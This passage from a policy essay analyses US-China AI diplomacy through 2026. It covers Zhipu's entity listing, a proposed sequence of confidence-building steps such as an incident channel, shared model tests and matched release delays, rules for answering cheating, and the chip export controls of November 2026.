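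Others thought the listing would damage cooperation whatever its motive. In *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025), MLex described the listing as a consequence of Zhipu's closeness to the Chinese government and expected joint efforts to suffer. A Chinese blogger quoted by Geopolitechs concluded that the Americans were determined to block a young competitor, and that China needed technology that it controlled. A manager at another Chinese company could easily have drawn a similar lesson about Seoul, since the only Chinese developer that had signed the commitments was, according to Geopolitechs, the first Chinese maker of large language models on the entity list.

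Chinese companies' later actions do not show that they drew this lesson. MiniMax and 01.AI signed about three weeks after the announcement, though they may have decided to do so earlier. Most large Chinese developers did not sign, but they had not signed in May 2024 either. There is also no evidence that the listing stopped Zhipu from publishing a framework. Six months later the company still claimed to have one, and MiniMax and 01.AI, which were not in the January rule, did not publish frameworks either.

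Signing brought Zhipu no visible reward from Washington, even though American officials openly use the Entity List to influence behaviour. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), Under Secretary Alan Estevez called the list a powerful tool for that purpose and said the changes showed both consequences and incentives. The incentive was for India, since the same rule removed three organisations under its Department of Atomic Energy from the list.

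According to the Asia Society, by 2026 Chinese contacts were requesting removal from the list more often than any other goodwill gesture, and they said it would require little sacrifice from Washington. That would be true only if the finding about Zhipu was wrong or out of date. If the company does help the Chinese military, removing it in exchange for a safety framework would be a bad bargain, because Zhipu could later withdraw the framework and keep any chips it had bought in the meantime.

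The committee that runs the list can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so the United States would also find it hard to fulfill an offer of removal. Public credit would have been much easier to give. Commerce officials could have said in January 2025 that the listing concerned only military work, and that they still expected Zhipu's framework in Paris and would welcome it.

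## Choosing the order of steps and answering exploitation

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments with no visible reward from Washington, then missed the deadline for its framework and faced no visible penalty. Small steps are unlikely to grow into restraint if taking them brings no reward and breaking them brings no penalty. A government that wants them to grow has to choose the order of the steps and decide in advance what it will do if the rival ignores a step, matches half of it or cheats.

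### The five steps compared

The ratings below assume a modest version of each step. The statement extends the Lima sentence to actions that inform a nuclear decision. The channel carries warnings about AI agents that enter the other country's networks. The joint research covers only verification. The shared test is public, and each side runs it on the same open-weight model. The companies promise to hold back any model that crosses a published threshold. Each entry gives a judgement and the main reason for it.

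| | Human control statement | Incident channel | Verification research | Shared test | Company commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Immediate cost** | Almost none: the US made this promise in 2022 | Low: a staffed office and some embarrassment | Low: a few scientists and small models | Low: the testers' time | Low at signing, high for a company that has to halt |
| **Rival's gain from cheating** | Small: its own system might malfunction | Moderate: a false warning could cover an attack | Small to moderate: a flaw in shared code could hide later cheating | Small: anyone can repeat the test | Large: its companies sell what others hold back |
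| **Time to detect cheating** | Possibly never: nobody can inspect launch software | Hours or days: the victim has its own records | Months: outside experts have to find the flaw | Days: testers can rerun a sample | Possibly years: companies run their own tests |
| **Permanent loss** | None: the US does not want automated launch | Small: a warning might expose a software flaw | Small: both sides publish everything | Small: developers could train on the tasks | Small for the country, perhaps large for the company |
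| **Strength as a signal** | Weak: an exploiter would sign too | Weak until someone sends an embarrassing warning | Moderate: each side helps build tools that could catch it | Weak: the model is already public | Weak for governments: they give up little |
| **Contribution to restraint** | Slight: it limits one military use | None directly | Indirect: it makes later limits checkable | Indirect: it supplies a measure for a limit | Direct: a company may withhold a model |

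Company commitments are the only step here that directly restrains AI development or release, but they also offer the most to gain from cheating, which might go undetected for years. The "moderate" rating for the signal from verification research is the most open to dispute, because a government that planned to cheat would have some reason to stay away from the research but might also join to learn how the checks work.

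### A proposed order

1. *Test the incident channel.* The United States sends an exercise message within a month, and China names an office to answer it. Unannounced drills follow.

2. *Publish one text on human control.* The two governments have already endorsed the principle, so they could do this in a day. Neither should count it as progress on AI development.

3. *Run one public test on one open-weight model.* Within three months, an institute in each country tests the same model, and the two compare their scores.

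4. *Start verification research at the same time.* It is slow, and the governments will need its results before they can limit the training of models.

5. *Turn company promises into a matched delay.* After about six months, each government makes its own developers wait before releasing a model that fails an agreed test.

The statement is easier to make than the channel is to set up, but it is a poor first step because nobody can tell whether the rival has kept it. A rival's agreement to it therefore gives a government little reason to try something larger. The channel is a better first step because a government can see whether a test message gets an answer. If Beijing never answers, the United States has lost a few hours of staff time and has learned not to rely on the channel in a crisis. The shared test has to come before the delay, because neither side would hold back a product over a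 score it didn't trust.

The steps also have to follow one another quickly. Two years passed between the Lima statement and the Shenzhen understanding. At that pace, five steps would take a decade, while Moonshot went from Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro in about three months.

### The case for starting with something costlier

The best argument for another order is that low-risk steps prove little and there may be no time for them. Suppose that starting with low-risk steps has a 30% chance of leading to real limits on AI, but takes 18 months to get there. A riskier first step has only a 20% chance but would produce limits in three months. If limits would be useful for the next 36 months, the low-risk route yields 5.4 months of restraint on average (30% of 18) and the riskier route yields 6.6 (20% of 33). The low-risk route does better only if the useful period is longer than 48 months. These numbers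 are invented and leave out what the first mover loses if nobody responds, but they show why someone who expects very fast progress might reasonably reject the order above.

As a costlier first step, the president could ask the leading American developer to delay its next model by four weeks, announce the delay a month ahead, and invite Beijing to respond without specifying how. This is practical, since OpenAI has already delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Beijing could not dismiss the delay as easily as a sentence about nuclear weapons, because the company would visibly lose sales.

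But the company could keep training and using the model privately, and Chinese developers would have to wait four more weeks for outputs to copy. Chinese officials might conclude that the delay protected the American lead. Pausing training would address that suspicion but use up almost a third of a 93-day lead.

Opening with a larger concession has a mixed record. Bush's large cuts in 1991 succeeded when both governments were ready to disarm, while Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing went unanswered for 19 months. Relations between the United States and China in 2026 are closer to the second case, at least on AI, because both countries are still racing. Starting with smaller steps is the better bet for now, but only with a deadline. If six months of drills and shared tests lead to no talks about a limit, the United States should try the four-week delay instead of holding more drills.

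### When to repeat, hold, withdraw or retaliate

The response rules below follow Osgood in continuing through a period of silence, but within limits. "Hold" means continuing the existing steps without adding a larger one. The time limits are judgements.

| What the rival does | First response | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | Repeat: take a step of similar size on another subject | Hold after three steps or six months |
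| **Matches part of the step** | Acknowledge it publicly, and take another step of similar size | Hold until the rival closes the gap |
| **Appears to cheat** | Hold, and ask for an explanation by a fixed date | Suspend the measure in question |
| **Provably cheats** | Withdraw from that measure, and retaliate once in proportion | End every measure with losses that are hard to recover |

How long a country should keep repeating a step that gets no response depends on how much it loses each time. The United States could send daily test messages for years without a reply, since it would lose little by doing so. Each release delay loses sales, so two unanswered delays in a row would be enough reason to stop.

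Partial matching is harder to judge, because governments tend to undervalue each other's concessions. Suppose each side sees only 80% of the value of the other's concession and matches only that much. After five answers, the steps have shrunk to about a third of their original size, although neither side meant to cheat. A government can prevent this by answering slightly more generously than seems fair, as long as it could recover the loss. It should not keep doing so for a rival that always stops halfway. If China named an office but refused night drills, the United States could thank it for the office, continue the daytime tests and put off anything that depended on a fast reply.

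Suspicion is a poor reason to retaliate. Suppose a monitoring system catches 90% of breaches but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the months when the rival is complying. If the rival cheats in one month out of twenty, only about 32% of alarms will be real breaches. If a second, independent source of equal quality also raises an alarm, the probability of a breach rises to 81%. The government should therefore look for another source while it waits for the rival's explanation, and protect itself in ways that don't harm the rival.

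After a proven breach, retaliation should be limited to the subject of the breach. If a Chinese company released a model that Beijing had promised to hold back, Washington could let American companies skip their next delay and say that the arrangement would resume after 60 days of compliance. A tariff would be a worse response, since Beijing could not easily tell whether it was a punishment or a move in the trade talks. A large secret training run would justify ending all limits on development immediately, because waiting could let the cheating side pull ahead. The incident channel should stay open in every case, because the two governments need it most when they have stopped trusting each other.

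### How sharing information could lead to restraint

A test result can limit AI only if the governments agree on its consequences beforehand. The 1988 nuclear experiment helped bring a treaty into force because the treaty already set a limit of 150 kilotons, but AI testers have no such limit yet.

The governments could choose a public cyber test and agree to delay the release of any model that fails it. A model would fail if, with its safeguards on, it completed a simulated attack in more than half of its attempts. The developer would then wait 30 days before release, improve the safeguards and take the test again. Both countries would apply the same rule to all their developers.

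The same rule would affect the two countries at different times. American models would probably fail first, and Chinese models would reach the same level six or seven months later if the present gap in cyber ability continued. Washington would have to delay a model and then wait half a year to learn whether Beijing would do the same.

China could make up for this by offering something immediately. Moonshot let customers use Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service for 12 days before it published the parameters, and it planned an 11-day gap for Kimi K3. If Chinese labs extended the gap to 30 days and gave outside testers fuller access, the testers could finish their work before anyone could download the model. The labs could still earn money from their own services in the meantime. This would be a small change for the companies, and it would allow more time for testing before publication, which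 can't be reversed.

The United States would give up some sales and some of its freedom to release first. A 30-day delay that affected only American models would temporarily reduce the 93-day public lead to 63 days, although the labs' private lead need not shrink. The government would need a way to enforce the delay, since its testing agreements with companies are voluntary. It would also have to stop using Chinese test failures to advertise American AI. China would have to slow its open releases, accept that a test partly chosen by Americans could delay a Chinese product, and give some office the authority to enforce the result.

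There is some Chinese interest in moving this way. After the Washington summit, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, suggested an agenda for the November dialogue. The agenda began with a shared definition of "major risk", which any pass mark would need. It also included deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report them. Neither government has announced an agreement on these proposals.

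Gilad Abiri went further in the Caixin article published after the Shenzhen summit, arguing that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, so the dialogue should next consider what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He added that an idea that has become American policy stands in the way. Trump's reluctance to accept guardrails that might reduce the American lead is an obstacle to any delay.

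The two governments could also evade the rule by setting a pass mark so lenient that every model passes. Choosing a mark that at least one existing model fails would prevent this. More basically, delaying a release does not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, for example to develop the next one. Restraint on development would also have to cover training and internal use, so verification research needs to begin early.

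### Chip controls and the mixed signals of late 2026

There was little sign of graduated reciprocation between September and December 2026. American officials announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi met in Washington, according to Kelly and colleagues, but a line requires both governments to take part, so this was a proposal rather than a unilateral step. The governments then negotiated matching texts. The extension of human control from nuclear weapons to major military operations looks more like a growing series of steps, although the evidence for it is Bessent's account.

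Meanwhile, Washington made several competitive moves. Around the start of November it ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). It also signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Asked about this on November 16, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson objected to "closed and exclusive" circles, China News Service reported.

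The new chip rule came out the same day, as Trump left for Asia. It was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power they were not allowed to buy. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned customers. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met.

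The Treasury was responsible for both of the clashing policies. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, and Bessent, who runs the Treasury, leads the American side of the AI talks. Poor coordination therefore seems a less likely cause of the clash, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) describes divisions in Trump's cabinet over how to deal with American chips reaching China.

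Supporters can defend the rule as closing a way around existing restrictions. Osgood did expect the first mover to keep its defences, but this rule strengthened them three days before a summit. Beijing also had little reason to think the tightening was over. On November 24, Caixin reported that Washington had put Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies on its export blacklist.

Washington may also have shown restraint without announcing it. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, is under criminal investigation over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. In ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggests that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have put off restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, Beijing could hardly answer a concession it didn't know about. Access to Nvidia's H200 chip is another possible incentive.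 AsiaOne reported Bessent's comment to CNBC that China could still buy the chip under licence but had ordered very few.

### Reciprocation, bargaining or managed competition

Three descriptions could fit these events, and they lead to different predictions.

| Description | What the governments are doing | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Graduated reciprocation** | Taking unilateral steps and enlarging them after a response | One side carries out a step before the other agrees to anything, and a larger one follows |
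| **Ordinary bargaining** | Trading AI promises for other things they want | AI talks stop when trade talks fail, or move forward when one side gets a concession elsewhere |
| **Managed competition** | Competing at full speed while trying to avoid accidents | The channel works even during disputes, but no agreement delays a model |

Bargaining explains where the talks took place. China's Commerce Ministry placed the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, alongside tariff cuts and new trade and investment councils, according to Global Times. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House then announced the AI channel together with positions on Iran's nuclear programme and tolls on international waterways. This grouping does not prove that the governments traded one item for another, because neither has said that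 it accepted the AI channel in return for something else, and both had reasons to want it anyway.

Managed competition is closest to how both sides describe their own policies. Bessent said in a November speech, as reported by The Straits Times, that the two countries had to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". After the Shenzhen summit, he insisted that human control of major military operations had nothing to do with competition, but also that American labs had to keep their lead. An October commentary from China Economic Net similarly called for both healthy competition to encourage innovation and dialogue to control risks, though it criticised technology and trade barriers.

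On the public evidence, the two governments are arranging managed competition through ordinary bargaining. Osgood's strategy requires an unprompted sacrifice, and neither side has made one openly. But three months is a short period to judge, and the public evidence would look the same if the two sides were exchanging favours without announcing them.

A trade dispute would provide the clearest test of whether the AI channel reflects managed competition or bargaining. The current trade truce expires in January 2027, and the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne suggests that Trump and Xi left the decision on maintaining it to their December meeting. BigGo Finance reported that they had agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it, but the Reuters report is the stronger source. If the truce collapses and the AI channel keeps running, that would favour managed competition. If Beijing stops answering test messages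 the same week, the channel was probably part of the bargain.

The December meeting seems likely to happen. Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reports that Trump said on December 5 that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Florida on December 14 and 15. The Russian news service Vesti reported that Trump also told Fox News the two would meet in Miami. Neither report mentions plans for AI. A named office on each side and a date for the first drill would be better evidence of progress than another general statement. An offer by either government to delay a model without a prior deal would be the first clear sign of graduated reciprocation.

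### Objections and replies

Critics of the talks worry that they give China time to catch up. The early steps in the proposed order carry little risk of this because they do not slow American labs or prevent new chip controls, as the November rule showed. The Megaspeed case is more troubling because, if Trump's suggestion is right, concern for good relations delayed enforcement against a company that may have been supplying China with the chips it most needed. Washington could reduce the danger by deciding export cases on their merits and on schedule, and by telling Beijing that it will continue to do so during the talks. This would cause some friction in meetings, but new restrictions would surprise Beijing less.

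Weak steps can also take the place of strong ones. The 1963 test ban ended American and Soviet explosions in the atmosphere and calmed much of the public's alarm, but both countries then tested underground for more than 25 years. A photograph of two presidents opening an AI hotline could have a similar effect. The only good answer to this serious objection is to announce a date for the next step along with each easy one. The case for refusing easy steps until a strong one is available would be more convincing if either government were close to accepting one.

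Domestic politics can undo almost any of these steps. ABC News reports that the House has passed a bill extending export controls to remote computing, while senators want Congress to review licences for selling advanced chips to China. A future president could drop the Shenzhen understanding without a vote, and China has often cancelled meetings to show displeasure. Each side will therefore discount the other's promises. Routine work by officials and military officers is harder to disrupt than a personal understanding between leaders, and requiring each side to give notice before withdrawing would also help.

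Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could move first if Washington was slow. California can't negotiate for the United States, but state law requires companies to publish safety frameworks, which people in Beijing can read. A change of government in Washington would not repeal that law.

Finally, other states and companies will keep racing, but that hardly matters for a hotline or a shared test, since neither slows anyone down. For a 30-day delay, the relevant competitors are those less than 30 days behind the models being held back. Nearly all of them are likely to be in the United States or China, where companies build nearly all frontier models. The more immediate problem is that the delay could leave out developers inside those two countries. If it covered only the companies on the Seoul list at the end of 2025, it would miss Moonshot, so both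 governments would have to apply the rule to every developer whose models could fail the test.
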